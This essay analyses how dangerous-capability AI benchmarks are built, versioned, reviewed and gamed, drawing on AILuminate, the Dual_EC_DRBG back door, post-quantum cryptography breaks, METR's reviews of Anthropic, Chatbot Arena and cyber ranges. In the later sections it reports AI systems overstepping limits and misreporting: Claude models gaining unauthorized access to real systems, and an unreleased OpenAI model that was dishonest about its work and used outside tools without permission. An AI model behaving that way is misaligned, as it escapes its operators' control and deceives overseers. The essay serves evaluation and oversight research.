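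OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then retracted the recommendation when its audit found that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. It would have been better to do the audit first. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed" but still describes the group's own evaluations on 484 of its tasks.

OpenAI's reasons are convincing because it published examples and its own model was among those that had seen the tasks. But a company that could retire a dangerous-capability benchmark by itself could do so just after its model got an awkward score, so the panel that looks after the suite should make the decision.

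### AILuminate's versions and prompt sets

MLCommons' AILuminate has one of the most developed systems for keeping prompts secret and issuing numbered versions. It mostly measures how often a chatbot gives harmful responses rather than what it can do. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could pass without producing anything useful.

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 as a proof of concept. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that it had more than 43,000 prompts, made by inserting descriptions of hazards into templates such as "I want to know how to". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) lists 13 hazard categories, of which version 0.5 tested seven. Version 1.0 came out that December with 24,000 new prompts in 12 categories, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks*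 (2024). It also replaced the public grading model with a private group of models. Because of these changes, scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). But a later MLCommons page lists English, French and Chinese and labels the safety benchmark as version 1.0. A reader who sees "1.0" next to a French score might not know which release it refers to.

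The prompts belong to three sets:

| Set | Who can read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, 12,000 per language | Anyone can download 1,200, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request | Companies test and improve their systems |
| Official, 12,000 per language | MLCommons, and the tested company if it logs them | Published grades |
| Reserve | MLCommons | Replacing official prompts and detecting overfitting |

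MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025), so the practice prompts are a fair sample of the secret ones, unlike the 60 harmless virology questions, and a system should score about the same on both sets. If a system gives harmful responses to 1% of the practice prompts but 2% of the official ones, the company has probably tuned it to the practice set, because the gap is far larger than the 0.3-point margin of error. If a system does better on old official prompts than on fresh reserve prompts, the official ones have probably leaked. MLCommons could also lend fresh prompts for other tests, and Trask and colleagues used private AILuminate prompts in their enclave trial with Gemini.

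MLCommons says in its FAQ that the 1,200 public prompts come from the practice set, but on its *Technical Users* page it describes them as a sample of the official test. If the second description were correct, a tenth of the secret prompts would be public. The FAQ is probably right, since it agrees with the 2025 paper.

A company that advertises a result must state the version number. It must label results from a withdrawn version as "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Ghosh and colleagues allow the use of such results only for internal development and in scientific papers that also report the newest version. A company that breaks the rules risks a public correction, limits on its use of MLCommons' trademarks, or a permanent ban.

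Challenging a grade is harder. After an official test, the company gets a report but can't see which prompts its system failed, because a list would reveal the secret prompts. It can email MLCommons, which says it will help explain a large difference between the official and practice scores. An independent reviewer who could read the disputed prompts would give companies a fairer hearing, and a public count of complaints would show outsiders how often MLCommons changes its mind. Outside checks of the prompts are also limited. For version 1.0, 15 volunteers each checked whether 30 to 50 prompts were realistic, and Ghosh and colleagues report only that the suppliers generally passed.

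In April 2026 MLCommons announced a system to replace prompts when statistics show that they no longer distinguish between models, rather than on a fixed date. After each change, MLCommons will recompute the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and ask for new prompts to fill any gaps. It will also record who wrote each prompt, when and how, and why it was included. MLCommons supports its case with BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks. AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 on it for longevity, while the median score of 26 benchmarks is 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the framework seems to have been developed from a questionnaire in AILuminate's paper, so the comparison deserves some caution.

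### Comparing scores from different versions

Suppose model A scored 52% on version 1 of a suite, and a year later model B scores 58% on version 2. The company has withdrawn model A, so nobody can run it on version 2. Each version has 400 questions, including 200 anchor items that appear in both. On the anchor items, model A scored 50% and model B scores 54%.

Model B leads by 6 points on the whole suite but by only 4 on the anchors, the questions that both models answered, so 2 of the 6 points may come from easier new questions. On the other 200 questions in its version, model A must have scored 54%, 4 points more than on the anchors. Model B must have scored 62% on its other 200, 8 points more than on the anchors. The new questions therefore seem about 4 points easier than the ones they replaced. They make up half of the version, so they add about 2 points to the overall score. This 2-point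 estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points if each model answered every question once, so the new questions might not be easier.

Writers can't prevent this problem by judging difficulty themselves. NIST's *New Report* describes tests of 22 leading models in which experts' difficulty labels for questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were only weakly related to how hard those questions were for the models.

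Whether the remaining 4 points are a real difference depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that someone could have asked. An attacker will ask new questions, so a claim about danger usually needs generalized accuracy.

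For the anchor items, suppose both models have a 50% chance of solving each of the same 100 questions. On each of the other 100, a given model either always succeeds or always fails. Both models solve 49 of these, only model B solves nine, only model A solves one, and neither solves 41. The table shows the margin of error for the 4-point gap.

| Type of accuracy | One run per question | Five runs per question |
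|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 7.6 points | 4.3 points |

With five runs, the team can be fairly confident that model B is better on these 200 questions, but not that it is better on similar ones. More runs would eventually remove the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but the team would also need more anchor items to reduce the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

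Keller and colleagues also show how to analyze the same data with a generalized linear mixed model, which uses all the results together to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, provided the method's assumptions about the questions hold. Reviewers can also use unusual difficulty estimates to find faulty questions. MLCommons plans to use a related method, item response theory, to decide when to replace prompts.

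None of these margins allow for leakage, and anchor items are more likely to leak than other questions because the team uses them for longer. Suppose model B is no better than model A, but 18 of the 200 anchors were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. It would then score 54%, which accounts for the whole 4-point lead. A company could cause this by accident if it logged the questions when it tested model A and the logs ended up in model B's training data.

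The team can look for leaked anchors by comparing companies' scores. If one company's new model improves much more on the old anchors than on other questions, and its competitors' models don't, the anchors have probably leaked to that company. The team can also replace 50 of the 200 anchors in each version, which leaves 150 for comparison with the previous version and retires every anchor within four versions. If the company still has model A, it can run both models on version 2 instead of relying on the anchors.

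## What open comment has achieved in cryptography and forensic science

No dangerous-capability benchmark seems to have gone through a full round of open comment and written answers, so evidence on how well these procedures work has to come from other fields. The examples from cryptography are one clear failure and one success, both at NIST. The example from forensic science is a recent ruling against a standards body that couldn't show it had dealt with a complaint.

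### A random-number generator with a back door

Encryption software needs secret keys that nobody can guess, and it makes them with a random-number generator. In June 2006 NIST published a guideline with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which protects American government communications but also intercepts foreign ones.

The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A fixed rule for adding points makes it possible to multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work out that number from the result. At each step the generator does two things:

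1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result's x-coordinate as random bits.
2. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d for which P = dQ. With d, that person can reconstruct the point sQ from a single output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. From then on, they can predict what the generator will produce, including other people's keys.

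Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace the warnings and the responses:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | NIST's John Kelsey privately asks where Q came from | A colleague on the project answers that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q openly, and had forbidden public discussion of it |
| 2005 | The cryptographer Niels Ferguson reports the possible back door to the standards committee | The drafters let users generate their own points but advise against it |
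| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen shows that the output is biased, like a loaded die | NIST publishes the generator in June with the bias |
| May 2006 | Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improve Gjøsteen's attack and call the generator insecure | The same |
| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow present the possible back door at a conference | NIST keeps the generator |
| November 2007 | Bruce Schneier tells readers of *Wired* never to use it | NIST replies that it has no evidence that anyone knows the secret number |

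NIST took comments on its draft from 16 December 2005 to 1 February 2006, so Gjøsteen's paper was a few weeks late. But NIST acted on other late comments, including one from 31 March. If a late objection demonstrates a real flaw, a benchmark developer shouldn't postpone it to the next review.

Gjøsteen described the practical impact of the bias as modest. The obvious remedy was to output fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door, a disastrous flaw. NIST instead let users choose their own points, but this remedy was almost worthless because a product could get NIST's certification only if it used the NSA's points.

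The generator also got into an international standard through an objection. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an ISO/IEC committee's draft on random-number generators. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO/IEC published a standard containing the generator two years later. Comment procedures favour whoever has the resources to write such a long submission, which on an AI benchmark would probably be an AI company.

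More than 50 certified products included the generator, and the security company RSA made it the default in its software. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. To measure the danger, Bernstein and colleagues worked with other researchers to replace the points in four software libraries with points whose secret number they knew. In most setups, a 16-processor cluster could then break a connection in about two seconds to three hours.

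Outside experts had found both flaws in the generator by 2007, but it took a leak to get it withdrawn. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked documents about an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using the generator. In April 2014 NIST (2014) removed it from the revised draft, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

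### What NIST changed afterwards

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains individual reports by seven outside experts. Edward Felten of Princeton wrote that NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time and deferred to the NSA. NIST staff told the experts that they had asked whether they thought the generator had a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a generator that could have one.

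NIST kept such poor records of its answers to critics that it later struggled to reconstruct its own decisions. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, concluded that NIST had been negligent but couldn't tell whether it had also been complicit. Good records would also have helped NIST defend itself if it was innocent.

NIST (2016) set out new rules for its cryptographic standards in a report known as IR 7977. NIST now has to:

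- publish and answer every comment on a draft, as far as the law allows
- give its reasons for every substantive change
- explain where any constants in a new algorithm, such as P and Q, came from
- acknowledge the NSA's significant contributions
- allow at least 90 days for comments on a new federal standard, and 30 on a guideline

NIST's AI testing centre made no such promises for its benchmark manual, AI 800-2, but it could adopt a better procedure that another part of the agency has had for ten years.

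NIST calls formal procedures "necessary but insufficient". Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, blames the failure on reliance on the NSA, an insular drafting group, a committee member who championed the generator, and poor record-keeping. He thinks the new procedures might help but mostly aren't enough, and he puts more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture. The rules may also need maintenance. NIST promised to review them every five years, but the web page for its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), last updated in August 2025, lists only the original edition.

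### How outsiders broke Rainbow and SIKE

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to propose replacements, and it accepted 69 proposals into the first round. The designers published their algorithms in full, and anyone, including rival teams, could try to break them. After each round NIST published a report explaining which candidates would continue and why.

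Rainbow, a digital signature method first proposed in 2005, was one of the last three signature candidates in NIST's competition when Ward Beullens of IBM attacked it in February 2022. His attack could recover a secret key generated with the second-round settings for the lowest security level in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop, and NIST didn't select Rainbow.

On 5 July 2022 NIST named its first four winners and kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, for a fourth round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that SIKE's designers hadn't thought to apply. NIST could hardly have known in advance whom to ask, which is a good argument for letting anyone try to break a candidate.

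NIST published the programme's first three standards in August 2024, and major web browsers already use one of them. In March 2025 NIST chose another algorithm, HQC, as a backup that depends on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the main method for agreeing on keys.

Researchers found both flaws before anyone had to rely on a Rainbow or SIKE standard, but only because the competition was slow. SIKE had by then been in the competition for more than four and a half years, and the method behind it dated from 2011. If NIST had held a single 60-day comment period in 2017, SIKE would very probably have passed.

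### A training standard that lost its approval

Forensic document examiners compare handwriting and look for forgeries. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences, an ANSI-accredited standards organisation, wrote ASB 155, a standard for training these examiners. Andrew Sulner, an examiner in private practice, believed it would exclude people who train part-time over four years rather than full-time over two.

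On 27 January 2024 Sulner and six others complained in writing that supporters of full-time training dominated the group drafting the standard. The Academy went ahead, and the standard was approved. Sulner appealed to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which held a hearing on 6 August 2026.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026) had a reasonable defence on paper. The largest interest category held 7 of the group's 25 voting seats, or 28%, which is below the one-third limit. Two earlier panels, one of them on a different standard, had rejected the claim of domination. The Academy also said it couldn't check Sulner's count of the two camps, because its application form had never included a question about how members had trained.

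The board reversed the approval because ANSI's rules require an organisation to investigate a written claim of domination, and the Academy couldn't show that it had. Its representatives suggested that its directors might have discussed the claim, but they had no minutes or letters to confirm this. The board added that one interest can dominate a group even when the numbers are balanced.

The board said it wasn't judging the standard's technical merits or whether the claim of domination was true. It rejected Sulner's complaint about outreach and left open whether the interest categories suited the subject. It also refused to order the Academy to restore the part-time option, because it has no authority over a standard's content. The two sides still disagree about what the text allows. The Academy points out that the standard sets no maximum length for a training programme, while Sulner says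 it permits extensions only in exigent circumstances. The Academy can try again once it has investigated the domination claim and documented its findings.

Anyone who sets up a group to write a benchmark can learn from the application form. A virology group might have the right number of academics, all of whom have disclosed their funding, and still not know how many have already taken a firm public position on how dangerous the models are. The group should ask applicants about this before it allocates seats.

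### What follows for benchmarks

Open comment works best when experts can test the draft themselves. To do this, Gjøsteen, Beullens, Castryck and Decru needed only the published design and a computer. The committee that first worked on Dual_EC_DRBG kept its drafts from the public, which made it hard to get feedback from academics, according to Kelsey in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. The developers of the virology suite should therefore release the grading program and the 60 harmless questions with the draft. An outsider could then give a model the answer options without the questions. If it still picked the right set much more often than the 3% expected from blind guessing, the options would be giving the answers away, and nobody could dismiss the finding as opinion.

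A correct objection achieves little if the standards body doesn't have to answer it. NIST kept the generator because the Department of Defense already used it and a back door seemed unlikely. Having to publish those reasons in 2006 might not have changed NIST's decision, but software companies could have read them and chosen one of the other three generators.

A complete record of good answers to comments shows only that the procedure was fair. If the Academy had written a few pages about Sulner's complaint in 2024, the standard might well have kept its approval without a word being changed. The committee that kept its drafts closed was itself accredited by ANSI, and it approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007. Someone who wants to know whether a benchmark's answer keys are right has to look at the evidence for those answers.

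The absence of objections is weak evidence too, as SIKE's long survival shows. It is stronger evidence if the developers can say how many people looked for faults and what they tried. Developers can pay a few experts to look, as Ellen Richey of Visa, another of the seven reviewers, suggested for especially complex or important NIST proposals. Preneel thought NIST was publishing more cryptographic documents than researchers had time to review, and the number of drafts on AI open for comment may soon cause the same problem.

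### Where the analogy breaks down

A cipher stays useful after its designers publish it, because its security depends on a secret key that users can easily replace. A benchmark is partly similar, with its rules and grading program like the cipher and its questions like the key. But questions, unlike random keys, can have errors in their answers, and each new one takes an expert hours of work. The questions therefore need checking more than any other part of the benchmark, but its developers can't publish them, and review by a few vetted experts is a poorer substitute for open attack than it would be for a cipher.

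Cryptographers can also settle most of their arguments. Once Beullens had recovered a secret key, Rainbow's supporters could no longer dispute the break at that security level. Some faults in a benchmark are almost as clear, such as a bug in the grading program. But finding out whether novices fail at troubleshooting or at obtaining materials would take a large trial with people rather than a calculation, and experts might still disagree about what the result meant. On such questions, comment on a benchmark will probably resemble the dispute over document examiners more than the attack on SIKE.

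The NSA's past advice is also relevant to classified tests. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor published a cipher called DES after the NSA had helped to change some of its internal tables, and nobody explained the changes. Many cryptographers suspected sabotage. They learned much later that the new tables protected DES against a kind of attack they hadn't known about (the NSA also got the key shortened, which did weaken it). With Dual_EC_DRBG the suspicion of sabotage was almost certainly justified. Outsiders had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart when it mattered. They are in the same position with the NSA's threshold for the White House's classified cyber benchmarks. The threshold may be excellent, but the agency's expertise isn't enough reason to believe that it is.

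Finally, cryptographers have strong reasons to attack each other's work, because breaking a leading candidate can build a researcher's reputation and eliminate a rival. Finding an error in a virology suite's answer key earns little recognition. A sponsor could create similar incentives with a competition in which teams each submit a specification, a grading program and harmless sample questions, then win prizes for finding faults in each other's entries. NIST warns that such competitions take a lot of time and money, and its post-quantum competition took almost eight years to produce a standard. A benchmark competition would have to be much faster, so it would catch fewer of the deep flaws that took cryptographers years to find. It could still catch leading answer options, bugs and ambiguous rules within a few months, before any company used the suite in a release decision.

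## Openly developed suites compared with lab-internal ones

Nobody can compare the two kinds of suite directly yet, because no dangerous-capability benchmark seems to have gone through full open comment. A direct comparison would need two suites on the same danger, one developed in the open and one by a company. Researchers would run both on the same ten or so models, then see which suite's scores better predicted how much each model helps novices in a real laboratory. That many laboratory trials would be very expensive, so for now the comparison has to rest on indirect evidence.

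The table lists a judgement on each of the six questions about a score. The judgements are based on the assumption that an open suite's method is public but most of its live items are secret.

| Question | Which kind probably does better | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Are the items correct? | Open, by a little | Evidence from audits of ordinary benchmarks |
| Do they measure the danger claimed? | Unclear | Argument only |
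| Did the tester push the model hard enough? | Lab-internal, if the company tries | Some evidence from outside testers with limited access |
| Was the tester independent? | Open, if the company doesn't run it | Evidence from outside reviews of one company |
| Had the model seen the items? | Neither | Evidence on leakage, but none that compares the two kinds |
| Can others repeat the result? | Open | Some evidence from shared cyber tests |

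### Correct items that measure the danger

An openly developed suite has a modest advantage in catching errors because the public could check everything except the secret questions. Outside reviewers often find errors that a benchmark's own team missed, as they did in the database benchmark BIRD. A company can invite outside reviewers too, and only vetted people could check the secret questions in either kind of suite.

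A test built by an outsider can still go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. People commenting on a written specification would probably not have caught this mistake, because it was in the setup of the test environment.

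Public comment could be more useful for difficulty ratings. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, sorts the hacking challenges in its FrontierCyber suite into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. The labels match the models' success rates only loosely. A company that set its danger threshold at "solves Hard challenges" would be relying on a weak label, and outsiders could point this out if the rule for assigning labels were public.

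So far, judgments about whether a suite measures the right danger rest mostly on argument. Open comment invites objections to the threat description, which a company hears only if it asks. But a company can see how people try to misuse its models, which a committee of volunteers can't. Realism also depends on funding. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, which cost money whatever procedure its developers follow.

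### Access and effort

The best argument for lab-internal suites is that a company can elicit more of its own model's capabilities than outside testers can. It can test versions without safety training, use unreleased tools, spend more on computing and ask the engineers who trained the model why it failed a task.

In an evaluation from June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before the model's release. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's capabilities quickly. The model did too well to establish a limit, and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of AI, but relied partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR would have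 needed less help with harder tasks, so both a shortage of difficult items and limited access restricted the evaluation.

Outsiders can test a model thoroughly if the company cooperates, as when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off. But opening a benchmark to public comment doesn't oblige companies to cooperate. The benchmark's specification could set a minimum effort for testing, such as ten attempts per task, a given computing budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A company that ran the suite itself would then have to meet the minimum or admit that it hadn't.

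Such a rule would be useful because the company is best able to elicit dangerous capabilities but has the least reason to try, since a low score makes a release easier to defend. Few published results fully describe the elicitation effort, so readers usually can't tell whether a company used its advantage.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

With a lab-internal suite, the company chooses the test, how much effort to put into it and what to disclose. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence on how much this matters, because METR read material that the public couldn't. The reviews cover risks from automated AI research and from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) rather than weapons benchmarks, but withheld evidence creates the same problem for readers in both cases.

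Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in a series of numbered claims that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide from testers. Three METR researchers read the company's internal version of the misalignment section and wrote a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

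They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and couldn't have known it.

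The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement itself. Good safeguards might also work for the next model, but if the risk was low because the model's capability was limited, the conclusion can't be relied on when a more capable model arrives, and somebody has to measure capability again.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers have to take METR's word for that, although METR would have had little reason to make it up.

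METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring. In a February report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, partly because of a survey on how people used its models internally. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to update the report, which would mean that an outsider's objection had led to a correction without any standards body.

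In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. With this wider access, METR came to a somewhat different conclusion about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

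METR's wider access did not extend to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are missing.

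The two versions of the August report show how a true statement can mislead. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version might reasonably have guessed 1.5. A rule requiring such reports to include the estimate and its range would prevent this.

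Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, for three reasons. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR also has too few people. Finally, Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

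Gyges is clearly right about authority. The evidence on independence is mixed, since METR has published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But a sincere reviewer can still give friends the benefit of the doubt, and readers can't detect that when they see only a minority of the most important evidence.

### How companies gamed a public leaderboard

A test that is open to everyone can still give misleading results. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking where anyone can type in a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

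Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard's organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested as many as 27 versions privately in a single month before it released Llama 4. The organisers hadn't stated this policy publicly, so most competitors didn't know they could do the same. The version on the leaderboard also didn't have to be the one available to customers. The researchers confirmed, using simulations and private versions of their own, that picking the best of several scores raises a model's rating.

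Companies also learned from the test itself. Providers of closed models received 61.4% of the contest data, with Google and OpenAI getting about a fifth each, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate on a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many examples of the kind of question people ask in the contest were enough to produce this gain, without a leak of any particular question.

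The organisers had quietly removed 205 of the 243 models from active comparison, although they officially listed only 47 as removed. Such removals can make the remaining rankings less reliable, because the rating method compares models partly through shared opponents.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests. They disclose this, and some of their evidence, such as the number of removed models, doesn't depend on their opinions. Still, other researchers should check the estimates of how much each company gained.

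Most of the remedies they propose are written rules. The organisers would publish every submitted score permanently, limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time, and list every model they remove. They would also remove equal shares of closed and open models and choose contests by a fair sampling rule. Under ANSI's procedures, a competitor could have objected that any of these rules was missing and received a written answer. Cohere had to write to the organisers privately, and it believes its questions partly prompted their December 2024 blog post about their policy.

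For dangerous-capability suites, where a company might rather publish its worst score than its best, public participation doesn't replace rules on submissions.

The Arena evidence also bears on whether a model has seen the items. A lab-internal suite can stay off the web, but the staff who train the model may know its results and its style. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about companies' alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. The published part of an open suite, by contrast, may reach every company. Its secret part is safest with someone who trains no models, and a company could ask such a person to hold its internal items too.

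Shared tests have a clearer advantage in making results repeatable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test hacking ability. It has run several companies' models on the network, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each of which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A lab-internal suite usually covers only one company's models, so readers can't tell from its scores whether a competitor's model is more dangerous. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up because most of the evidence is secret.

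### Results that stop a release

A company can act on its own test results immediately. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

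*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the unreleased model had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The case shows that internal tests can lead a lab to abandon a commercial plan, but both faults are alignment problems, so it isn't an example of a dangerous-capability suite blocking a release.

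A dangerous-capability result had already changed OpenAI's plans in August, though less drastically. After preliminary evaluations, OpenAI couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability for its upcoming Astra model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections less than four weeks after that announcement, which is shorter than the 30-day comment period for the first notice alone in the American standards process.

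No standards body or outside tester has this power over a company. But the company can decide not to use it, and the public learns only about the cases that the company discloses or somebody leaks. Two good examples from OpenAI don't show how often internal results get overruled.

These cases suggest that a company's results are more believable when they hurt the company. OpenAI gave up launching a more capable model, and it is hard to see what it would gain by inventing the problem. The same goes for an admission in Anthropic's August report, described in the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that the company had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological requests for eleven months. A high dangerous-capability score is less convincing as an admission because it also advertises a powerful model. A low score that clears the way for a release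 needs outside support the most, because it is the result a company hopes for. An openly developed suite would therefore add more credibility to reassuring results than to alarming ones.

### Are standards too slow?

Critics of standards can point to AISI's cyber tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved an industrial control system range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

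On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised the Zero Energy network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Reliable success on this network came at most eight months after the first success on the small network.

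The institute also tracks a "time horizon", the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, measured in human experts' time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute's estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and that newer models have since exceeded the projections. The table applies both estimates to the standards procedures. The periods in every row but the last leave out the time for writing and revising a draft.

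| Procedure | Length | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, fastest | 20 weeks | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| American, with one ballot and one recirculation | 21 weeks | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| ISO/IEC, default periods | 38 weeks | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |
| ISO/IEC, maximum before the final vote | 36 months | 23 times | About 200 times |

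The last figure assumes three years of steady growth, so it isn't a literal estimate. But the objection is sound for any standard that contains its own test items. If a committee had proposed "The Last Ones" as an international standard in April, on the day a model first completed it, the committee would still have been working on it on 1 December under the default periods. By then, the best models could get through much harder networks.

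Lab-internal suites also become outdated. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. METR's 38 tasks had a similar problem with Mythos 5. A company can replace its items without asking anyone, which saves at least 20 weeks, but it still has to find people who can write harder ones.

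The usual reply to the speed objection is to standardise the method and let the items change. For a cyber range, the method would cover the number of attempts, the computing budget, the starting access, whether defenders are active and whether the model's safeguards are on. A rule requiring testers to report any departure from the planned starting access would have been equally useful for the April and December ranges.

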